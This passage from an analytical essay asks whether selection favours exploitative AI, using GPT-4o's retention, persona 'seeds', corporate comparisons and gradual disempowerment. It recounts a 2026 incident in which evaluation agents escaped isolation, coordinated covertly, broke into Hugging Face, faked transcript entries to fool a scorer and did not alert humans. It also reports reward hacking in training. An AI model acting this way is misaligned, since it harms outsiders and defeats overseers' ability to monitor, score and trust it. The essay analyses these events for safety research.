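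GPT-4o's later history is a clearer case of users keeping a model in service. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

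Hendrycks had imagined a companion so charming that its users would protest its removal, and the protests over GPT-4o came close to this. But people also missed GPT-4o's writing style and the working habits they had built around it. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so they were not asking for the most sycophantic version. Their protests delayed the model's removal by about six months, which is an advantage in Lewontin's sense, but we don't know that exploitative behaviour caused it.

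A model's traits can persist in later models after it is retired. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had influenced the personality of its later models. Users may simply have got a better product if that feedback made the later models warmer, but if it made them more flattering, GPT-4o's flattery carried over into its successors.

### Personas that users pass on

Adele Lopez's 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes a stranger way for chatbot behaviour to spread. Some people, mostly users of GPT-4o, had long conversations in which the chatbot took on a named persona that often had mystical interests and claimed to be conscious. Some of these users then posted prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, that others could paste into their own chats to produce a similar persona.

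Seed prompts could fit Lewontin's conditions better than whole models do. They differ from one another, pasting one makes an exact copy, and some probably attract more people than others. A persona could also be exploitative if it persuaded someone to spend hours promoting it instead of sleeping, working or seeing friends.

The evidence that this is happening is weak. Lopez relied largely on public posts, which over-represent people who want to publicise their chatbots. Someone who tried a seed and lost interest probably wrote nothing about it. Personas can also be similar without descending from one another. If thousands of people have similar conversations with the same model, they may get similar characters because of how OpenAI trained it.

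Scholars who study old manuscripts face much the same problem, and they solve it partly by looking for shared copying errors. Two personas that used the same phrases might both have got them from GPT-4o, but if the prompts behind them contained the same odd misspelling, one person had probably copied from the other.

Whether a seed spreads depends on how many new posts each post leads to:

new posts = readers × share who try the seed × share of those who post a version

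If 1,000 people read each post and 2% of them try the seed, 20 people try it. If 10% of those people post their own version, each post leads to two more on average and the seed spreads. If only 4% do, each post leads to 0.8 more and the seed dies out. Lopez's essay collects cases and does not measure these rates. To show that exploitation helps seeds spread, someone would also have to compare seeds for demanding personas with seeds for undemanding ones.

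### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents whose model had not yet reached any customers. In a cyber-security evaluation, tens of thousands of these agents tried to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Many found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

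OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

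Most of the agents wanted to cheat in the evaluation. Many had impossible tasks, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended method. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, and the scorer OpenAI actually used would have accepted those answers.

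The agents' cooperation was more surprising. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. One agent with a large budget of computing time expressed concern about giving it up, but agreed after others urged it to. Hendrycks had warned about this combination of altruism towards other AI systems and harm to people outside the group. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, which can explain the behavior without a history of competition between groups.

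A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the message board whether it could email a real person to request access to some data. When another agent vetoed this as manipulation, the third complied.

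Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in, often after acknowledging that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none that alerted them. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to accept the agents' own view of events, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

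### Why the intrusion is not yet evidence of selection

Agents that joined the attack did not leave more copies than agents that refused. OpenAI had launched them all, and nearly all were instances of the same model, so selection had very little inherited variation to act on. The agents differed mainly in their tasks and how long they could work on them.

These differences explain a good deal. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there:

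(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. So the misconduct seems to have come largely from persistent planning in a hopeless situation, which can happen without any history of selection.

After the incident, OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. This is a further reason not to treat the misconduct as a fixed trait, although anyone running the models without that prompt and software could see much more of it.

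Something closer to selection happened among the methods the agents shared. One agent created a mailbox on the board on 9 July, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent independently created its own mailbox and told others how to leave messages in it. This one received replies, and other agents copied the arrangement. The process involved variation, copying and unequal success, but the convention spread because it made a crowded board easier to use.

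A more worrying example is a method for faking entries in an agent's own transcript. At least three agents succeeded at this before the method became common, but the version that spread was one its inventor had packaged with code for others to use. Eventually at least 96 agents faked entries successfully. The others probably copied the method to deceive the scorer, so its deceptiveness helped it spread. But ease of use may have mattered more than deceptiveness in determining which version caught on.

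The best reason to suspect that rewards encouraged the misconduct comes from training. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

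Most of the cheating was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites, and OpenAI says it sometimes wants an agent to find a shortcut. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common during one training run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

In these examples, breaking the rules brought a reward, and training made rule-breaking more likely. That is close to the second premise of the evolutionary argument, with reward in place of copying. Like most training, it is not selection in Lewontin's sense. But the difference may not matter to a developer that wants to prevent the behaviour, since it would have to change the rewards either way.

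OpenAI's explanation also needs an independent check. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and Brennan and colleagues point out that the July events do not establish how the agents acquired it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such misconduct can be traced to particular training runs. One test would be to retrain an earlier version of the model without rewarding rule-breaking and give it the same impossible tasks. If it attacked outsiders just as often, those rewards would explain little of the behaviour.

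### How the behaviour outlasted the first repairs

Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in a store of software packages that OpenAI provided. In early July, their activity overloaded the store and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. A new message board appeared on 8 July, one day after the evaluations restarted. OpenAI says the agents behind it used a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier activity. Deleting the messages had no effect on whatever the model had learned.

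The opposite also happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator access. They did not need to inherit the method through their parameters. To remove a harmful practice, a developer may therefore have to correct the model and clear out everything its agents have written, including notes, tools and stored instructions. Rana and Singh's proposal to record the lineage of prompts, memories and tools would help.

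OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but those on duty advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Detecting harmful behaviour does not correct it unless someone with authority decides it is serious enough to stop.

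On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began acting much faster. It cancelled the evaluation that day, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. Its report leaves room for restricted use later. Still, the misconduct led OpenAI to use the model less, whereas the evolutionary argument depends on misconduct leading to more use.

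This correction was more likely because the victim, Hugging Face, is a technology company. It noticed the intrusion, investigated it and announced it publicly before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. People who pay a small hidden fee or receive subtly bad advice are much less likely to investigate. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, which could make it less reliant on victims to notice intrusions.

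### Which models developers keep

Competition can also change developers' standards for choosing among models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

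If every developer adopted this condition, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can be in the lead. If a significant lead means six months and the three best developers are a month apart, none of them would have to pause, however poor their safeguards were. The condition would therefore provide the least protection when competition was closest.

Anthropic's change to a rule about its own development supports Hendrycks's claim that competition weakens precautions. It is not an example of exploitative AI spreading, because it did not by itself cause a more harmful model to replace a safer one. One company rewriting its policy is also adaptation rather than selection. Selection would occur if developers with looser policies grew faster and others copied them, and more harmful models might then be released.

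In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Here the variants were the new model and those OpenAI already offered, and OpenAI held back the new one because of its conduct. Of these examples, this is the clearest case of selection on conduct, and it favoured good conduct. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned in October, so competition did not force it to release whatever performed best. The decision came two months after its agents had attacked another company, when a second incident would have been especially damaging. Self-interest may explain the decision as well as principle does, but either motive would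 have had the same effect on which model people used.

The case is weaker evidence about harms that a developer would find profitable. An agent that ignores its limits endangers its owner as well as outsiders, so OpenAI had its own reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. The misleading sales agent from the opening example would probably pass the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

A developer can withdraw a model only while the developer controls all the copies. The UK AI Security Institute has run simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

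## Would exploitative AI be more dangerous than exploitative firms and states?

The last premise of the evolutionary argument is that advanced AI would do more harm than firms, states and markets already do. Some critics think large companies are the greater danger, because they already have the qualities that people fear in machines.

### Are corporations already misaligned superintelligences?

A misaligned superintelligence is a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task and has goals that conflict with what people want. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 post by Tim Maly on the blog Quiet Babylon, responds to a story about such a machine. In the story, people press a button whenever an AI gives a right answer, until the AI works out that it would get more presses by killing everyone and taking over the button. Maly replies that companies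 that maximise profit are already something similar. For a long time, he argues, firms made money largely by inventing things that improved people's lives. But the pursuit of profit only ever roughly matched human welfare, and firms may now be powerful enough to pursue profit in ways that damage welfare. Maly admits that he made the comparison hastily, and that the history of colonialism and racism complicates any claim that profit used to serve people well.

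The neuroscientist Romain Brette makes a fuller case in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, calling large multinational companies "profit robots" because they are designed to pursue a single measure by any available means, even without malice. They are also hard to control. Other institutions with the same goal own most of their shares (by Brette's figure, individuals directly own only 6% of Shell), and no single country's laws fully bind them. They spend heavily on advertising and lobbying, which influences the customers and laws that are supposed to restrain them. Companies also treat laws as costs rather than as the moral limits a person may see in them. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel engines to hide their true emissions during official tests, and customers couldn't punish the company because they didn't know.

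Much of this is well documented and is a good reason not to treat existing institutions as a safe baseline. Brette's point about ownership is weaker, because the funds that own these companies mostly invest on behalf of people, such as future pensioners.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, uses the same analogy to question the fear of AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she sets out the usual argument that AI threatens human survival: AI systems will pursue goals, most goals are disastrous if a powerful enough system pursues them, and very capable systems will be able to take control. She then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations". The argument still sounds plausible, but most people don't expect corporations to wipe out humanity, so she thinks the argument proves too much.

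Grace acknowledges that there may be good reasons why corporations are less dangerous than AI. For instance, they consist of people and may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. But anyone who relies on such a difference has to state it and show that AI lacks the same limitation. Those who make the evolutionary argument have to do this too.

### What corporations lack

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, proposes differences between the two. Companies outperform individuals at tasks that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. Companies have much less advantage at tasks that can't be divided. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 would have done best to choose its strongest player, and would have played little better than that person. In 1999, Garry Kasparov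 beat a worldwide team of chess players who discussed and voted on their moves. The article argues that business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design.

A larger staff can still help with strategy by suggesting more ideas, but the returns fall quickly. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten ideas will score about 123 on average, the best of 100 about 138 and the best of 1,000 about 149. Managers also have to recognise the best idea, so a company rarely acts on a plan whose merits they can't see.

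AISafety.info, an introductory website, makes a similar point using Bostrom's terms. Companies come close to "collective" superintelligence, many minds working together, but they lack the "speed" and "quality" kinds. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. Speed matters most for whether outsiders can control a company. A company can do a huge amount of work at once, but people still have to read, meet and argue before each important decision, which gives journalists, rivals and regulators time to respond.

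Arbital points out that companies also have to deal with other large companies, governments and trading partners that think at the same speed as they do. And the law can punish managers personally. A manager who had a rival's chief executive killed would risk prison, while the shareholders would take most of the gain. Tobacco companies did enormous harm, but their staff would have refused to carry out a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

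Brette says that a company cannot go to prison, but American courts imprisoned a Volkswagen engineer and a manager in 2017 for their part in the company's fraud. The threat of prison had not prevented the fraud, which ran for years with the help of several employees. People are much more likely to help deceive strangers than to help with something that would kill them, so staff are a better safeguard against extinction than against exploitation.

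Arbital compares companies with a hypothetical AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips, and which can improve its own code and run copies that cooperate perfectly. Such an AI would be more dangerous than any company, but the comparison assumes abilities that no system has yet shown. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from society, and that a genius in the Stone Age would have struggled to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. An AI system slightly cleverer than a person would also depend on society, working in an economy where it might own nothing and earn no wages while its owners kept the proceeds.

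Grace's argument is strong against fears about one such system but weaker against fears about a vast number of copies. She agrees that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

### Firms, states and AI compared

In this table, E marks an entry that rests on evidence and C marks a conjecture.

| | Firms and states | AI systems in use | Advanced AI |
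|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Major decisions often take weeks or years (E) | Respond in seconds, though people still make many decisions (E) | Act too fast for people to check (C) |
| Copying | Slow and inexact, as with Toyota's methods (E) | Exact and quick, if there is enough computing power (E) | Exact, as with other software (E); possibly without permission (C) |
| Internal disagreement | Staff argue, leak and resign, but often comply (E) | A few agents object, but copies often behave alike (E) | Copies cooperate almost perfectly (C) |
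| Dependence on people | Need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers (E) | Need people to build and run their computers and power supply (E) | Need few people or none (C) |
| Legal accountability | Courts can fine firms and jail managers, but seldom reach rulers (E) | The law acts on developers and users (E) | Nobody clearly answers for systems without an owner (C) |
| Ease of shutdown | Courts can close a firm, but removing a government may take a revolution (E) | Easy for copies a developer hosts, but not for downloaded ones (E) | Very costly once the economy relies on them (C) |
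| Physical and financial reach | Armies, factories, land and vast sums of money (E) | Software and accounts they can get access to (E) | Whatever firms and states have handed over (C) |

Firms and states are clearly more dangerous than AI systems today. AI systems can already be copied faster and more exactly than institutions can, but they have much less physical and financial power, and people can usually switch them off. The case that advanced AI would be worse depends on the table's last column, which is almost entirely conjecture.

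Some of these differences depend on choices people have yet to make. For example, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, proposes "A-corps", companies that AI systems would run and people would own, so that victims would have an identifiable company to sue. The paper considers the objection that this would help AI take over the economy. It replies that AI will become an important part of the economy anyway, and that losing power to A-corps may be no worse than losing it to other AI systems. That reply is not very reassuring, but victims would still be better off if they had someone to sue.

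### How institutions could stop needing people

People could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need human labour and thought. That need gives people some protection even in countries where they cannot vote. A company has to offer its workers enough to keep them, and a government whose people are sick and uneducated will collect little tax.

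If AI could do the work more cheaply, this protection would weaken. People could still vote and shop, but without wages many would have less to spend, and governments would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would pursue existing incentives more efficiently, including those that already reward harm. Losing influence in one area could also lead people to lose it in another. A company that grew rich through automation could lobby for laws that favoured more automation, and the resulting profits would pay for more lobbying.

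Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the "intelligence curse". Rulers who can sell oil need an educated and productive population less, so they have less reason to provide schools or allow freedom. Automated industry might affect rulers in the same way. The argument also resembles Tilly's account of rulers who made fewer concessions when a foreign patron armed them.

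Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, 70 of them from taxes on wages. A repressive measure would gain its leaders 20 units but provoke strikes that halved the wage taxes. The strikes would cost them 35 units, for a net loss of 15. If automation had cut wage taxes to 10 units and other taxes had made up the difference, the same strikes would cost only 5 units, and the leaders would have a net gain of 15.

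Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive if they exist before the money arrives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But it overstates the comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments have shared much of their wealth while allowing little political freedom. The proposed tax could have a similar result, because it would pay for public services but make the government depend on AI companies for its income.

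*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together, so correcting a single faulty model would not prevent it. But automation alone is not a catastrophe. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people would be permanently disempowered only if they lost effective influence over civilisation's direction and had no realistic way of ever recovering it, though they might still be prosperous.

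For example, suppose people control the whole economy at first, but each year 1% of their share passes to uses that nobody chose. After a century, they would control only 37% of the economy. But if the economy grows by 5% a year, that 37% would be about 48 times as large as the whole economy was at the start, so most people might see little reason to complain.

### Would people let this happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that people would still own the AI systems. If the systems earn no wages, all income will go to the human owners of capital. Even if they did earn wages, competition from new copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. This would produce great inequality, but some people would still be in charge.

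The post also argues that the heads of governments and AI companies would be unlikely to lose power if their AI systems were loyal and truthful, because they would be few enough to negotiate with each other and their own advisers would warn them of the danger. It estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a rough personal guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible.

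Ordinary savers may not own the right assets, particularly if most growth is in private companies whose shares they cannot buy. Powerful people also have less freedom than they seem to, since a chief executive who gives up profits to keep people in control may be replaced by someone who won't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if every AI system is faithful to its user, because people will keep handing over power voluntarily.

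*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest version of the theory it criticises. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers who prefer flattering assistants that play down distant risks. People with more sense avoid these products and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Others adopt beliefs that justify what they already do. Selection is important in this version, but it acts on people and companies as much as on AI systems.

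The objection is mainly about who would do the exploiting. If the post is right that power would end up with a small elite, that would still be very bad for everyone else. If a few hundred people owned an economy that hardly needed anyone else's labour, they could exploit the majority more thoroughly than any present company can.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different, sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, their withdrawals can make it fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of AI could cause political conflict and resistance long before AI could replace everyone. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity and thinks it could redirect or reverse the trend.

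*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead describes a future in which people do not revolt, because automation improves their lives at first and resistance seems pointless. Neither forecast has much evidence. However, strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance would have the best chance early, before automation removed that need.

### AI inside the company

Brette mainly worries that AI will make companies more powerful, whereas many of these arguments treat AI and existing institutions as rivals. Estep, too, describes developers acquiring computers and money for models that need not want either. When a company uses AI to sell insurance, its customers are dealing with a single system that includes managers, software and a profit target. To judge what the AI adds, we need to know how the company's behaviour changes when it hands work over to it.

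*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this question by comparing single agents with groups that divided labour as a firm does. In the main experiments, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. One kind of group was a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns sent each other emails. It worked on ten business problems drawn from cases in which American federal agencies had accused companies of harming the public. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Its problem was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, a lender that had allegedly raised its profits by discriminating against borrowers.

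The other kind was a software team that had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. It also had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the groups did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, an AI judge scored proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher, partly because they refused harmful assignments more often. When Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters scored 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 without knowing which kind of system had written them. Single agents averaged 0.72 and groups 0.38.

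The division of labour seems to have caused much of the difference. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended not to consider who might be harmed. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. On one software team, an agent that had written a more balanced program itself still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. In corporate scandals, too, often nobody sees the whole scheme, or those who do are kept out of meetings.

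A firm-like structure doesn't always make AI agents behave worse. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap, although in one case the single agents already had low ethics scores.

No human companies took part, so we can't tell whether the AI groups behaved worse than people would have. No agent left copies of itself, either. But a company that compared the two arrangements only by business results would choose the group and get its lower ethics score too. This is the problem of correlated traits again, but here companies copy the structure of the group.

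### Could AI restrain exploitative firms?

AI is also easier to oversee than human staff in some ways. An auditor can offer the same model the same temptation a thousand times, which is impossible with a chief executive. Investigators can search a complete record of what an agent wrote, as they did after the Hugging Face attack. If a model behaves badly, its developer can retrain it and replace every copy the developer hosts. These advantages are limited because a model may behave differently during a test, but companies cannot examine their managers as closely.

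A manager may hide a defect to protect a bonus. Developers can build AI systems without such personal ambition, which would remove one source of exploitation. But a loyal system would still serve its owner's ambition, and might do so more effectively than a human employee with a conscience.

The greatest benefit might come from giving capable AI to the people companies exploit. In the earlier hotel example, a shopping assistant that read the terms would notice the charge at the desk and choose the honest hotel. If most travellers used such assistants, the other hotel would lose business by hiding the charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could also represent people's interests in politics.

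Cheaper inspection would help regulators in the same way. If AI monitoring raised the chance of catching a polluter on Alexander's lake from 10% to 80%, the fine needed to deter polluters would fall from $2,990 to about $374.

Companies would have AI too. Grace imagines that better advertising would meet better resistance, and that brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant defence lawyers, so little would change overall. A person's AI assistant could also take a commission from the hotel it recommended. Ordinary people would benefit most if their assistants were as capable as the companies' systems and worked only for their users, but companies can usually afford to pay more for AI.

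*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful. It suggests that people whose AI systems help them flourish will visibly do well, so others will copy them, while people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will lose money and status. Selection would then favour helpful AI. This is more likely where people can see the results quickly. The post also argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let well-aligned AI make decisions could be a serious mistake.

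### Dangers that remain if selection is weak

Even if selection has little effect on advanced AI, for instance because developers keep firm control of copying, several differences between AI and existing institutions would still matter. One is how many people a single fault can affect. Suppose a human adviser with a bad habit sees ten customers a day, while an AI adviser with the same habit sees 100,000. If the regulator takes thirty days to act against either, the human will have harmed 300 customers and the AI three million. Early detection would therefore prevent much more harm with AI than with human staff.

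Copies are also less likely to disagree. Suppose a fraud needs fifty employees to cooperate, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all fifty cooperate is about 8%. If fifty copies of one model do the work and always react alike, the chance is 95%. Real employees are less independent than this, because managers can hire willing people and hide the fraud from others. Copies do not always agree either, though only a few agents held back from the attack on Hugging Face. If a model reliably refused to commit fraud, uniformity would be an advantage because the company would lose its whole workforce at once, but the company could then look for a more compliant model.

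Dependence on AI makes any fault in it harder to correct. If the AI systems running a country's payments and electricity have a 5% chance of causing damage worth 1,000 units, the expected loss is 50. The government should switch them off if doing so costs 5 units. Once so much relies on them that switching them off costs 200, a government that weighs only these costs will leave them running, even though the risk is the same. Banks that are too big to fail already present this problem, and AI could extend it to most of the economy.

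Replacing people who can say no could be most serious when a state does it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator needs security forces willing to carry out orders. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Automated forces might have obeyed that order. A government that owned such forces could oppress its people without their labour, taxes or consent, even if the AI had no goals of its own.
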